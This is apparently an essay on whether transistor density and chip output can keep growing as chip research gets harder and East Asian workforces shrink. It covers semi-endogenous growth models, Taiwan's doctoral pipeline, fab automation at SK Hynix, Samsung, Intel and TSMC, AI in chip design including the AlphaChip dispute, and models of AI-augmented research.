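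Other economists question whether ideas are getting harder to find. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed the patents of all American companies over 45 years and found that the number of patents per unit of research was rising. Growth that patents did not account for had weakened. The magazine Asterisk suggests that ideas might be harder to sell. That can hardly be the problem with AI chips in 2026, when customers want more than TSMC can make. The patent result is compatible with the chip result. If researchers file as many patents per unit of research as before, but a doubling takes 18 times as much research, each patent must contribute less to the doubling.

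The fall in research productivity may also be partly temporary. The share of American workers in research has tripled since the 1960s (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024, *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*). The new researchers were less able on average than the existing ones, and Ekerdt and Wu estimate that average ability fell by 49 percent. This effect stops when the share stops rising. When such models account for it, the long-run growth rate they predict is 1.85 times as high. Dividing spending by wages should already correct for some of the effect, because weaker researchers usually earn less, but it cannot correct for all of it, because the average ability of other graduates also fell as more people went to college.

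The factor of 18 is therefore uncertain, but none of these criticisms brings it close to one, so chipmakers did need much more research to keep up the pace.

### Jones's model of a shrinking population

In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones, who had also worked on the 2020 study, asked what happens when ideas get harder to find and the population shrinks. He used a semi-endogenous growth model, in which steady progress needs a growing number of researchers:

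growth rate of A = α N^λ A^(−β)

Here A is the stock of knowledge, and N is the population because Jones assumes for simplicity that anyone can have ideas. The constant α sets the scale. The exponent λ is below 1 if extra people partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates.

If the population grows at a steady rate n, knowledge eventually grows at the rate λn/β. If the population is constant, knowledge keeps growing without limit, but ever more slowly. If the population shrinks, knowledge can't grow past a finite limit.

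Let the population shrink at the rate η, so that N = N₀e^(−ηt). Multiplying both sides of the growth equation by A^β gives

A^(β−1) × dA/dt = α N₀^λ e^(−ληt)

Integrating from the start to time t gives

(A^β − A₀^β)/β = (α N₀^λ/(λη)) × (1 − e^(−ληt))

The initial growth rate is g = α N₀^λ A₀^(−β). Dividing by A₀^β and substituting g gives

(A/A₀)^β = 1 + (βg/(λη)) × (1 − e^(−ληt))

As time passes, the last bracket approaches 1, so knowledge approaches the ceiling

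A*/A₀ = (1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β)

The ceiling exists because a shrinking population can do only a finite amount of research. If λ is 1 and the population falls by 1 percent a year, all future research adds up to 100 years at today's level. Hanson used the same kind of finite sum to estimate how much innovation remains.

For the economy as a whole, Jones used either β = 3 with λ = 1, or β = 2 with λ = 3/4. If initial growth and population decline are both 1 percent a year, the formula gives a ceiling on income per person of 1.59 times today's level for the first pair of values and 1.91 times for the second. If ideas did not get harder to find, the ceiling would be 2.7 times today's level.

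(Jones also says that reaching the halfway point takes 85 to 133 years. Those figures match a decline of 0.5 percent a year. At 1 percent, his formula gives 49 to 73 years.)

Jones adds that a society can wait too long to raise its birth rate. In his main example, once productivity growth falls below about 0.1 percent a year, extra people would produce so few new ideas that even the best policy ends in stagnation. No chip-producing country is near that point. He presents the model as a possibility worth studying, not a forecast, and notes that AI could produce enough ideas to keep growth going.

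The relevant population is that of all countries that create ideas, because knowledge crosses borders. In the model, Taiwan's birth rate therefore matters only to the extent that Taiwan contributes to the world's research.

### What the model implies for chip density

The same equation can describe chips if A is transistor density and N is research effort instead of population. Under Moore's law, density grows 35 percent a year (g = 0.35). Bloom and colleagues divide the yearly fall in research productivity, nearly 7 percent, by this growth rate to estimate β at about 0.2. At that value, doubling the density makes research about 13 percent less productive. In the whole economy, where β is 3, doubling productivity makes research 88 percent less productive.

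With λ = 1, research effort must grow by βg = 7 percent a year to keep chips improving at the same pace. The table compares this with three other paths.

| Research effort | Effort after 20 years | Density after 20 years | Doublings in 20 years | Years to reach 1,100 times today's density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 7% a year | 4.1 times today's | 1,100 times today's | 10.1 | 20 |
| Stays flat | the same | 80 times | 6.3 | 44 |
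| Shrinks 1% a year | 18% lower | 60 times | 5.9 | 57 |
| Shrinks 2% a year | 33% lower | 46 times | 5.5 | 103 |

If research effort stopped growing, chip density would double almost four fewer times over twenty years. If effort instead fell by 1 percent a year, density would lose another 0.4 doublings, which would delay reaching 80 times today's density by about two years. Most of the slowdown would occur even if the number of researchers only stopped rising, which could happen long before world population peaks.

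The decline in effort matters more over longer periods. After 40 years, density would be about 790 times today's with flat effort and about 400 times today's, or half as much, with effort shrinking by 1 percent a year. Steady growth in effort would have increased density 1.2-million-fold, so the end of growth causes a far larger loss than the decline does.

That order stays the same under different assumptions. If λ is 3/4, the same history implies a β of about 0.15, and density rises 120-fold with flat effort and 93-fold with shrinking effort. Nintil's count of TSMC and the equipment makers implies a β of about 0.3, and density rises 43-fold with flat effort and 35-fold with shrinking effort.

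Actual chips have improved much more slowly than in the example. TSMC's density gains from 5 to 2 nanometers come to at most about 11 percent a year between 2020 and late 2025, less than a third of the example's rate. Starting from 11 percent and keeping β at 0.2, density would rise ninefold in twenty years if effort grew by the 2.2 percent a year needed to hold that pace, 6.2-fold if effort stayed flat and 5.4-fold if it shrank by 1 percent a year. Companies have raised research spending much faster than 2.2 percent a year while density gains shrank, so research has probably become harder more quickly than a β of 0.2 implies.

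Transistor density may also hit a physical limit before it reaches the ceiling set by shrinking research effort. If effort shrinks by 1 percent a year, that ceiling is about 33,000 times today's density. The densest logic circuits have roughly 300 million transistors per square millimeter, so each transistor occupies a square about 58 nanometers wide. At 33,000 times the density, the square would be 0.3 nanometers wide, barely larger than a silicon atom. Chipmakers could get around this limit only by stacking many layers of transistors.

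AI customers also pay for speed, memory and low power use, which designers and packaging engineers can improve without smaller transistors. The example shows that growth in research effort matters much more than a slow decline, but its multiples are not forecasts of AI computing power.

### Where more research effort could come from

World population roughly doubled between 1971 and 2014, while research effort on chips rose 18-fold. If population had not grown, the same increase in effort per person would still have raised total effort about ninefold. Population growth therefore accounts for less than a quarter of the increase (measured in logarithms, as for chip sales).

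Future growth in research effort can also be split into changes in population and changes in effort per person. To grow by 7 percent a year for twenty years, research effort must quadruple. If the population stays constant, effort per person must quadruple too. If the population shrinks by 1 percent a year, effort per person must rise fivefold. Population decline therefore adds to the required increase in effort per person, but most of that increase would be needed even with a constant population.

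Money is not the immediate obstacle. The 20 largest chip companies spent nearly $99 billion on research in 2024, 17 percent more than in 2023, according to TechSpot. That is only about 5.5 percent of the chip sales forecast for 2026. In the longer run, research could again take too large a share of sales. In *The R&D Crisis redux*, Hutcheson (2025) recalls warning about twenty years earlier that research spending was growing by 12 percent a year and sales by only 6 percent. He predicted that research, development and engineering would take 40 percent of sales by 2020. Companies avoided this by merging and sharing research, and in 2023 they spent 17.7 percent of sales on research, according to DIGITIMES. Hutcheson thinks further mergers can save very little.

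Chip companies could also hire researchers away from other fields. The world spends very roughly $2.7 trillion a year on research and development, and chips account for about 4 percent of it. If chip research grew by 7 percent a year while the total stayed flat, it would take about 30 percent of the total after thirty years. Other industries and governments would resist long before that, so this source of researchers could last a decade or two but not a century.

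Research spending can rise faster than the number of trained researchers. If Samsung or SK Hynix doubles a researcher's pay to keep her from leaving, she counts as two effective researchers in the statistics. Such raises will probably account for some of the next increase in measured research effort.

Drawing a larger share of the population into research has a similar drawback, because it lowers researchers' average ability. By Ekerdt and Wu's figures, the share of Americans in research tripled while average ability fell by 49 percent, so effective research labor per worker rose by only about half. Average ability would fall less if employers recruited able people who now stay out of research for reasons other than ability, such as the many South Korean women who do not study engineering. Laboratories can also buy more machines or use AI systems for part of the work.

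Recruiting more researchers raises growth only while the share of people working in research is rising. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) extends the semi-endogenous model to include capital and research spending. In this model, a larger research share raises the level of technology, but the long-run growth rate still depends on population growth. Jones reaches a similar conclusion about education. More schooling makes each generation more capable, but every generation starts from nothing, and 16 years of school cannot produce ever-growing ability.

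### New researchers in China and India

If more countries reach the frontier, they could postpone this limit for decades. Around 2020, UNESCO counted about 9,000 researchers per million people in South Korea, about 1,600 in China and about 260 in India. If India reached China's rate, it would add nearly 2 million researchers, about four times as many as South Korea has. Most wouldn't work on chips, but chip companies would have a much larger pool to recruit from.

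Neither country yet does much of the industry's research. Chinese companies accounted for about 2 percent of chip research spending in 2023, according to DIGITIMES. They have grown since, with heavy state support, but export controls force many of their engineers to reinvent machines and processes that already exist elsewhere. Work on a Chinese EUV machine may matter a lot to China but add little to the world's best chips. In the model, such duplication lowers λ. If the controls ended, or if Chinese engineers found a better method than ASML's, their contribution would be much larger.

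Indian engineers contribute mostly to chip design, often for foreign companies. Very few move to Taiwan. Hsinchu Science Park, the center of Taiwan's chip industry, issued new work permits to 139 Indians in 2022, more than twice as many as to people from any other country.

Aging in East Asia also has less effect on chip research because companies based elsewhere fund most of it. About 62 percent of the industry's research spending in 2023 came from companies based in the Americas, nearly all of them American, according to TechInsights' *America's Chip Suppliers Continue to Dominate R&D Spending*. Taiwanese companies accounted for 14.4 percent and South Korean ones for 8.1 percent. If research in those two countries fell in line with their working-age populations by about 2050 and stayed constant elsewhere, the world total would fall by only about 8 percent.

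That calculation understates Taiwan's importance for transistor density. Nvidia spent $12.5 billion on research in 2024 and TSMC spent $6.36 billion, but Nvidia's research does little to make transistors smaller. TSMC's process researchers work mostly in Taiwan, and few people elsewhere could replace them.

### Taiwan's doctoral students

The number of doctoral students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in Taiwan fell 13 percent, from about 15,000 in 2014 to about 13,000 in 2023, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's *Semiconductor Human Resource Development Measures and Activities in Taiwan* (2026). This is a bad sign if chip research needs growing effort.

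Low births explain at most part of the fall in Taiwan's doctoral student numbers. Judging by births, the number of Taiwanese aged 25 to 32 fell by about 9 percent over the same period. But the number of doctoral students outside science and engineering held steady at about 16,000, so the entire fall in doctoral students was in science and engineering.

Good jobs are a likely cause. Taiwanese companies approach outstanding students before they graduate, according to the Japanese agency. At TSMC's starting pay for engineers with a master's degree, a student who spends four more years on a doctorate gives up more than NT$8 million. The chip boom may thus be drawing people away from the universities that train its future researchers. The immediate harm is limited because much of the work of developing a new process requires only a master's degree, and enrollment in Taiwan's master's programs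 in these fields has been growing.

Taiwan's education ministry projects a further decline in graduates in all subjects between 2023 and 2039, of 5.5 percent for doctorates, 5.7 percent for master's degrees and 21.3 percent for bachelor's degrees. The projected fall in doctorates looks too small. People who finish a doctorate at 31 in 2039 were born in 2008, when Taiwan had about 200,000 births. Those who finished at the same age in 2023 were born in 1992, when it had about 320,000. If the share of each cohort that earns a doctorate stayed the same, the number of doctoral graduates would fall by 38 percent. To limit the fall to 5.5 percent, Taiwan would have to raise that share by about half or bring in many foreign students.

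People born in Taiwan in 2025 will turn 31 in 2056. If they earned doctorates at the 2023 rate, they would receive about 1,150 across all subjects, compared with about 3,400 awarded in 2023. TSMC could hire foreign researchers or move more research abroad by then, but it could no longer rely on Taiwanese universities for most of its scientists.

### Age and invention

Smaller cohorts of graduates also raise the average age of researchers. *Publish or Perish* (2023), a study of 5.6 million biomedical articles published over three decades, found that the quality of a scientist's research declines steadily over their career. Earlier studies often missed this decline because better scientists keep publishing for longer, so a sample of active 60-year-olds leaves out many of the weaker scientists that a sample of active 30-year-olds includes.

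For an employer, which researchers stay active matters as much as the decline. Gerald Marschke, an economist who worked on the study, says in the University at Albany's *Mapping Innovation, Output in the Publishing Life Cycle* that researchers who remain active are more able on average than young ones. A laboratory with many older researchers may therefore do well if the weaker ones have left. A shortage of researchers could weaken this advantage, because a company that cannot find replacements will try to keep everyone.

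Findings from biomedical papers may not apply to chip laboratories, where large teams share machines and someone who remembers why a process failed ten years ago can save months. Longer training may matter more than declining quality. The economist Benjamin Jones found that the age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors did their best work rose by about six years over the twentieth century, mainly because they started later. If a chip researcher starts at 30 instead of 24 and retires at 65, the career shrinks from 41 years to 35. An industry would then need 17 percent more entrants to keep the same number of researchers.

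The effect of age itself is probably small by comparison. Suppose each extra year of average age made researchers 1 percent less productive, which is an invented figure. If the average rose from 40 to 45, effective research effort would fall by about 5 percent, less than one year's growth at the rate Moore's law used to require.

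## Automation in chip factories and chip design

A chipmaker that cannot hire enough people can buy machines to do some of the work, and factories in aging countries have generally done so. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) compared how fast 60 countries added industrial robots between 1993 and 2014. It measured aging as the expected rise, from 1990 to 2025, in the ratio of workers over 56 to workers aged 21 to 55. Companies added about 1.6 more robots per thousand industrial workers in countries where the expected rise was 10 percentage points larger, compared with an average of 3 across all the countries. Aging alone explained about 35 percent of the differences between countries.

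The economists argue that people under 56 do most of the manual work in factories, so when these workers become scarce, their wages rise and robots become worth buying. Other results in the paper fit this explanation. Current and future aging predicted robot purchases, but past aging did not. Aging also had no effect on purchases of computers or hand-operated machine tools, which do not replace production workers.

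Causation could also run the other way, if countries with many robots attracted fewer young immigrants and therefore had older populations. To rule this out, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each country's aging from its birth rates between 1950 and 1984, which later robots cannot have affected, and found nearly the same link between aging and robots. The check is weaker for the 31 OECD countries, where past birth rates predict aging less well, though they still found an effect using a test designed for that problem. South Korea was aging fastest and adding the most robots, so it alone could have produced much of the result. The link shrank in some checks for such outliers but did not disappear.

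In a workforce of 1,000 people, a rise in the ratio from 0.4 to 0.5 means 47 fewer workers aged 21 to 55. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), the same economists estimated that each robot in the United States displaced about three workers nationally and six locally. At those rates, 1.6 robots would replace 5 to 10 of the missing 47. Other machines would replace some of the rest, but the earlier study on aging does not show that automation fully makes up for the loss. Many of the robots it counted weld or lift parts in car factories, and fabs automated their own lifting and carrying long ago.

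Manufacturers in Taiwan put 78.9 percent of their new investment into machines in 2026 as they failed to fill jobs, according to Shu. That share is hard to interpret without one from an earlier year, because machines make up most of the cost of a fab. A chip boom would produce a high share even if every factory had all the workers it wanted.

### What machines and people do in a fab

Around 2000, chipmakers began opening fabs for 300-millimeter wafers, where vehicles hanging from ceiling rails carry sealed boxes of wafers between machines. SK Hynix is adding AI to this system, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030* (2026). Digital Today describes route-planning software for robots that drive around the fab. SK Hynix expects mobile robots and robots with cameras to cut its stock of spare parts by about 30 percent. People still repair the vehicles and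 rails. Hardly anyone carries wafers by hand in these fabs, so better routing will help mostly by reducing the time expensive machines spend waiting.

Software also does the routine part of process control. If a measurement shows that a machine etched slightly too deep, the software shortens the next etch, and engineers step in when the error exceeds a set limit. AI models can estimate the result from the machine's sensors, so the fab has to measure fewer wafers. Engineers still develop the settings for each new product, which takes many test wafers. SK Hynix has built an AI model that predicts the shape an etch will leave, according to 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스, 반도체 공정 분석 30배 가속한 비결은 엔비디아 AI*. Its etching processes have at least five steps. With ten possible settings for each step, there would be 100,000 combinations, far more than anyone could try on real wafers. But the company's Kim Jung-hwan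 said that new machines and materials arrive every year, so a model stays accurate for a much shorter time than in other industries. (The 30-fold speedup in 박's title comes from running heat and stress calculations on graphics processors. It does not measure the etching model.)

Inspection machines scan wafers automatically, and image-recognition software sorts the defects by type. Finding the cause takes longer, because the fault may lie in any of several hundred earlier steps. Do Seung-yong, SK Hynix's head of digital transformation, said in March 2026 that AI had cut processing times by more than half in areas such as defect analysis and equipment maintenance. That does not mean the company needs half as many people, because an engineer who finds a cause in one day instead of two will probably spend the second day on another defect, which will reduce the number of faulty chips.

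Scheduling is harder in chip factories than in most others because each wafer returns to the same kinds of machine dozens of times. Software has long chosen which box of wafers a machine takes next. AI can plan further ahead, and engineers can try a new schedule in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the factory, without stopping production. Managers still decide which customer's order goes first when a critical machine fails.

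Maintenance needs far more human work. Technicians shut down a machine, open its vacuum chamber, clean or replace the worn parts, close the chamber, and run test wafers to check that the machine works as before. Sensors can predict when a part will fail, but someone has to change it. Two maintenance engineers told 손 (2026), in *가끔 내가 '무인 편의점 알바인가' 해요" 반도체 장비 '파수꾼' 비정규직 PM*, that even high technology needs people in the end. They have an interest in saying so, but Samsung also seems to think that maintenance needs people for now. Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, expects preventive maintenance to be the first job for Samsung's new fab robots, because it still depends heavily on engineers.

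AI already helps diagnose machine faults. Samsung shares live production data with about 60 partners, mostly equipment suppliers, according to *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* (Saleem, 2026). A supplier can then work out what is wrong with a machine without first sending a technician.

Intel has published some of the most specific results. For eight months it used a group of AI agents to monitor the equipment that supplies its fabs with pure water, cooling, gases and chemicals (이, 2026, *인텔 팹에 들어간 '에이전틱 AI'…이상 감지 30% 단축·750만 달러 절감*). When a reading looks wrong, the agents collect the data and similar past cases, suggest a cause and draft a work order, which an engineer must approve. Intel found problems 30 percent faster, and one case saved about $7.5 million a year. Technicians' workload fell by 15 to 20 percent, and the system saved over 120,000 hours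 of labor a year.

At 1,800 hours per person, 120,000 hours is the work of about 67 people. If these hours are the same 15 to 20 percent, the system covers the work of only about 330 to 440 technicians at a company with tens of thousands of employees. It reduces the time spent on paperwork and searching, but technicians still do the repairs. The result is useful, but Intel would have to repeat it on thousands of production machines before a fab needed noticeably fewer people.

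Installing the machines is even less automated. A large fab's machines need about 100,000 connections in total. *SK Telecom puts SK hynix fabs into an NVIDIA Omniverse twin* (Buntz, 2026) reports that TSMC uses a digital twin called FabTwin to evaluate layouts before the machines arrive. This can prevent expensive mistakes, but pipefitters, electricians and the suppliers' engineers still make the connections. SK Hynix plans to open the first cleanroom of its new Yongin fab in February 2027 and ship the first production wafers in the fourth quarter, according to *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹* (ETNews, 2026). Installing and adjusting the machines therefore takes most of the eight to ten months in between.

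Construction companies can assemble pipes and wall sections in a workshop, where robots can do some of the welding. Crews still have to fit everything together on site, and South Korea's crews are already much older than its chip workers.

### The Korean plans for self-running fabs

SK Hynix wants to have an "autonomous fab" by 2030. According to Do, the fab would use AI to help make decisions, robots and automated vehicles to do physical work, and a digital twin to test changes safely. Samsung (2026) announced in March that it would turn all its manufacturing, which includes phones as well as chips, into "AI-driven factories" by 2030. Saleem reports that its chip division is aiming for fabs without workers.

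By late 2026 both companies were still at an early stage. SK Telecom, a sister company of SK Hynix, tested a digital twin of SK Hynix's fabs in 2025 and will introduce it in phases, according to IEEE ComSoc's *SK Telecom applies digital twins to SK Hynix semiconductor fabs*. In June 2026 NVIDIA and SK Hynix announced an agreement to develop these twins further for "fully autonomous fab operations" (NVIDIA, 2026). By August SK Hynix had begun installing AI systems on a line in Cheongju that packages and tests finished chips, and it expected to finish evaluating them by the end of the year, according to Korean reports cited in 东方财富网's *AI重构半导体产业？* (2026). Packaging is a sensible place to start because a mistake there is less likely to ruin months of work on a wafer than one in the main fab.

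Samsung has filed patents for a system that connects different kinds of robots to inspect and maintain equipment together, according to 이데일리. Its chip division has also set up a robotics team under vice president Lee Seok-won to automate work still done by hand, ETNews's *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다* (2026) reported on November 26. Samsung is unlikely to run fabs without maintenance staff just four years after forming its robotics team. The robots will also have to work on machines that suppliers designed for human hands, and fabs keep such machines for ten years or more.

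SK Hynix is still recruiting the people that a self-running fab would replace. In November 2026 it advertised for production workers, including maintenance workers and machine operators, and dropped its education requirements, according to 정 (2026), in *성과급 평균 8억 전망까지…SK하이닉스가 전한 새로운 채용 소식*. A growing company can hire and automate at the same time, but it would have less reason to recruit beginners if it expected their jobs to disappear by 2030.

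SK Hynix and Samsung seem to be automating for reasons other than low birth rates. Do told a conference that SK Hynix had to get more out of its existing fabs because AI demand was growing faster than chipmakers could build new ones, according to The Korea Times (2026). Saleem thinks Samsung wants to weaken its union after a costly dispute over bonuses. Robots bought for these reasons would also help with a shortage of young workers. South Korea's smallest cohorts start to reach 22 in the late 2030s, so the plans could be delayed by five years and still be in time.

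### Output per worker at TSMC

TSMC has published its staff numbers and wafer shipments for many years, so it is possible to check how much work automation has saved so far. The table uses figures from its annual reports and results. Wafers of other sizes count in proportion to their area.

| TSMC | 2015 | 2025 | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees at year-end | 45,300 | about 91,500 | +7.3% |
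| 300-millimeter wafers shipped | 8.8 million | about 15.0 million | +5.5% |
| Wafers per employee | 194 | 164 | −1.6% |
| Revenue per employee | NT$18.6 million | NT$41.6 million | +8.4% |

TSMC made fewer wafers per employee in 2025 than in 2015. In 2022, a record year for shipments at the time, it made about 209 per employee, but that was only 8 percent more than in 2015. Revenue per employee more than doubled over the decade because TSMC earned 2.6 times as much from each wafer.

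The wafers also became much harder to make. TSMC moved from 16 to 3 nanometers in four major nodes. If each added 10 percent more patterned layers, the middle of BCG's range, a wafer at the newest node needed 46 percent more layers. If the average wafer's layer count had grown by the same percentage, layers per employee would have risen 24 percent, or 2.2 percent a year. The number of transistors made per employee rose several-fold, because a 3-nanometer chip fits about seven times as many transistors into the same area as a 16-nanometer chip.

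These figures probably understate how much labor automation has saved inside the fabs. TSMC's staff include its researchers, whose numbers grew, and people hired for fabs that had not yet opened. Faster machines also raise output without replacing anyone. ASML's 2023 EUV machine can process about 220 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous model, without needing a proportional increase in technicians.

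The Korean memory makers' sales are a poor guide to output. SK Hynix's sales per employee more than tripled between 2015 and 2025, but memory prices swing so much that a year of high prices can look like a large gain in productivity. Company headcounts can also leave out people who work in the fabs. The maintenance engineers whom 손 interviewed do not have regular jobs, and if a contractor employs them, the chipmaker's output per worker does not count their hours.

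### AI in chip design

Automation has been far more successful in chip design. Engineers at Intel drew the company's first microprocessor, with 2,300 transistors, by hand around 1970. Nvidia's Blackwell processor from 2024 has 208 billion, about 90 million times as many, while the number of designers grew far less. Engineers now describe what a circuit should do in a language such as Verilog. Software turns the description into logic gates, places them on the chip and connects them with wires.

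AI has taken over some of the decisions that affect a chip's layout, but people still make many of them. Every new node requires a new library of standard cells, the small building blocks from which software assembles a chip. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in March 2026 that moving the library to a new node used to take eight engineers about ten months, and that an AI program now does it overnight on one graphics processor. That saves less than seven years of one person's work per node, a small saving for a company with over 40,000 employees.

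AI's ability to write hardware code has improved quickly. In June 2025 Nvidia researchers published *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems*, a test of 783 design and verification tasks. The best models solved no more than 34 percent of the code-writing tasks on the first attempt and had particular trouble with verification. *Design Conductor*, a 2026 paper from the startup Verkor, describes an AI agent that designed a complete small processor in 12 hours from a 219-word description. The paper reports a speed of 1.48 gigahertz for the processor and a benchmark score close to that of a cheap laptop processor from about 2011.

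Verkor's agent had an easier job than the designers of an AI processor. It used RISC-V, an open instruction set with public tests and simulators that it could check its work against. It also followed manufacturing rules that researchers wrote for university courses, so no fab could make the chip as designed. But the agent completed every step from a written description to a finished layout, which is a large advance on the 2025 scores, and the models behind such agents have improved since.

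Verification, checking that the design does what it should, may limit the savings. In a 2024 survey for the design software company Siemens EDA, only 14 percent of chip projects produced a chip that worked correctly the first time it came back from the fab, and 75 percent finished late. AI can write and run far more tests than people can, but if the same model misreads the specification and then writes both the circuit and its tests, the tests will pass even though the chip is wrong. Fixing such an error may require paying for new photomasks and waiting months for new wafers, whereas software can be fixed with an update, so engineers will probably keep checking AI's chip designs for longer than they check its software. Cadence said in February 2026 that its new agent made engineers up to ten times as productive at writing and testing designs, but that is the best case, and whole projects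 will speed up much less.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

Google's AlphaChip is the best-known and most disputed use of AI in chip layout. Its developers, led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie, described it in *Nature* in 2021. The program places a chip's large blocks, such as memories, one at a time, and is then scored on how long and crowded the wires are. By practicing on many designs, it learns which placements score well. The developers reported that it took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human experts.

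Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce this result with the code Google had released. In 2023 they reported that older methods, including commercial software and a search technique from the 1980s, usually did as well or better. Igor Markov, who works for the design software company Synopsys, added that the original paper left out details needed to check its claims. He also suspected that the program had benefited from starting positions from commercial software.

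Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied in 2024 that Kahng's team had not let the program practice on other chips first, which was central to the method, and had given it much less computing power. *Nature* investigated and let the paper stand, with an addendum. Google says it has used AlphaChip for several generations of its own AI processors. In the 2024 generation, the program laid out 25 blocks, with wires 6.2 percent shorter on average than in the human experts' layouts.

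Google's reply makes a strong point about practice, because a program that learns from experience should be tested after it has had some. But outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on Google's confidential designs, and beating human experts does not show that AlphaChip beats the best existing software. AlphaChip evidently works well enough for Google to keep using it, though it has not been proven better than what other companies could already buy. Whether it is better matters little for the supply of workers, because placing the large blocks is a small part of designing a chip.

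Automating chip design would also save labor mainly in the United States and other countries that already have enough young engineers, because most designers of AI processors work there.

### How fast output per worker would have to rise

Suppose a chipmaker wants its output to grow by 8 percent a year while its workforce shrinks by 1 percent a year. Output per worker must then grow by

(1 + 0.08) / (1 − 0.01) − 1 = 9.1 percent a year

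After ten years, each worker would have to produce 2.4 times as much, mostly because demand grows. Even with a constant workforce, output per worker at the company would have to rise 8 percent a year. The shrinking workforce adds only 1.1 percentage points to that rate.

TSMC's output of wafers per employee has fallen by 1.6 percent a year. If that continued, increasing wafer output by 8 percent a year would require 9.8 percent more staff every year. TSMC would need about 233,000 employees by 2035, but it would have only 83,000 if its workforce shrank by 1 percent a year. Even with the estimated gain of 2.2 percent a year in layers per employee, 8 percent growth would require 5.7 percent more staff each year. The 2.2 percent gain would be more than enough to keep output constant with a workforce shrinking by 1 percent a year.

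The target is easier to reach if output is measured in transistors. Transistor density rose by at most 11 percent a year between the 5-nanometer and 2-nanometer processes, which would have raised transistors per employee by 9.2 percent a year, just enough to meet the target. But most of the density gain came from the step to 3 nanometers. At the slower pace of the step to 2 nanometers, transistors per employee would grow by only 3.1 percent a year.

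AI would therefore have to save a lot of work inside fabs, and maintenance could be hard to automate and limit total output however well the other tasks go. If technicians held half the jobs in a fab, roughly the American share, and the fab automated 90 percent of everyone else's work but none of theirs, it would need 55 percent of its present staff. Output per worker would rise 1.8-fold, enough for about seven years of growth at 9.1 percent a year. Automating the remaining 10 percent of the other workers' tasks would add less than 14 months.

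Intel's result would help less. If AI cut every technician's workload by 15 to 20 percent, output per worker would rise by 8 to 11 percent, which covers about one year. A robot that could open, clean and reassemble an etching machine would help a fab much more.

The past decade may be a poor guide to how much labor chipmakers could save if they had to. TSMC spends a small share of its revenue on pay and was able to hire nearly everyone it wanted, so it had little reason to save labor. It would have a much stronger reason in the 2040s, when Taiwan's smallest cohorts start work.

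## AI systems as a replacement for missing researchers

In Charles Jones's 2022 growth model, knowledge stops growing when the population shrinks because only people have ideas. If computers can do research too, the number of researchers also depends on how many chips the world makes:

effective researchers = people + computing power / computing needed per AI researcher

An "AI researcher" here means enough running AI to do one person's research. Computing power has grown far faster than any population, and better software reduces how much computing power each AI researcher needs.

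A hypothetical industry has 100,000 human researchers and AI that does the work of 1,000 more. The number of human researchers falls by 1 percent a year, while the amount of work the AI does grows by 50 percent a year. Total research effort shrinks in the first year because the AI adds less work than is lost through the decline in researchers. By the seventh year, effort is growing by about 7 percent a year, the rate once needed to sustain Moore's law, and after eleven years AI does half the work. If the number of human researchers had stayed constant, total effort would have been only 6 percent higher in that year and less than 3 percent higher four years later.

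The example treats AI and people as interchangeable, which is the assumption that economists dispute most.

### Conditions for growth with a shrinking population

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, studied research that uses more computing but still needs people. In their model, knowledge A comes from research capital K, such as computers and laboratory equipment, and from researchers L:

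growth rate of A = b K^c L^m A^(−β)

The exponents c and m measure how much capital and people contribute, b sets the scale, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, which is the growth rate of knowledge g plus the growth rate of the population n. Growth is steady when the extra capital and people just make up for the harder ideas, so c(g + n) + mn = βg. Solving for g gives

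g = (c + m) n / (β − c)

The economists used data on 151 computer-vision models to estimate that deep learning research is about five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering in general. They calculated that if all American research became this capital-intensive, productivity would grow at 1.7 to 2 times its average rate over the past 70 years.

That gain depends on a growing population. With the paper's illustrative values of β = 0.5 and m = 0.4, raising capital's share of research costs from 6 to 30 percent increases long-run growth from 0.9n to 1.7n, where n is the population growth rate. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, long-run growth rises from 0.9 to 1.7 percent a year. If the population is constant, growth fades to zero at either share.

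The result changes when c is larger than β, because each addition to knowledge then pays for more than enough capital to find the next. Growth can accelerate even if the population shrinks at a rate η, but only if it starts above

g = (c + m) η / (c − β)

Suppose AI took over everything researchers do, so that c rose to 0.57 and m fell to zero. If the population shrank by 0.5 percent a year, knowledge would have to be growing by more than 4 percent a year already, several times its usual rate. The threshold is so high because people still make the goods that pay for the computers. (These values are also optimistic. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy implies that ideas get harder to find more than twice as quickly, and c would then be smaller than β.)

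Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, therefore considered AI that can replace workers everywhere. Output then depends only on knowledge and machines, Y = A K^κ, where κ is 1 if doubling the machines doubles output. If λ again measures how much research effort adds to knowledge, growth accelerates when

κ + λ/β > 1

Bloom and colleagues' estimates put λ/β at about 0.32 for the American economy, so κ only has to exceed 0.68. This condition does not depend on population. Investment can build more AI workers as it builds more machines, but it cannot shorten the 22 years or so needed to raise and educate an engineer.

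The price of chips does matter. In a second calculation, without any new ideas, Erdil and Besiroglu found that the economy would grow by more than 30 percent a year if an AI worker cost less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. They put the cost at about $15,000, from the price of hardware and an estimate of how much computing a human brain does. At that cost, s has to be 20 percent, which is ordinary for a rich country. If expensive chips tripled the cost to $45,000, s would have to be 43 percent, which very few countries have ever managed. Equipping as many AI workers as the United States has human ones would also take about $2.5 trillion, more than the whole world was expected to spend on chips in 2026.

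Erdil and Besiroglu thought widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century was about as likely as not. They took seriously the objection that some inputs could hold back all the others.

### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

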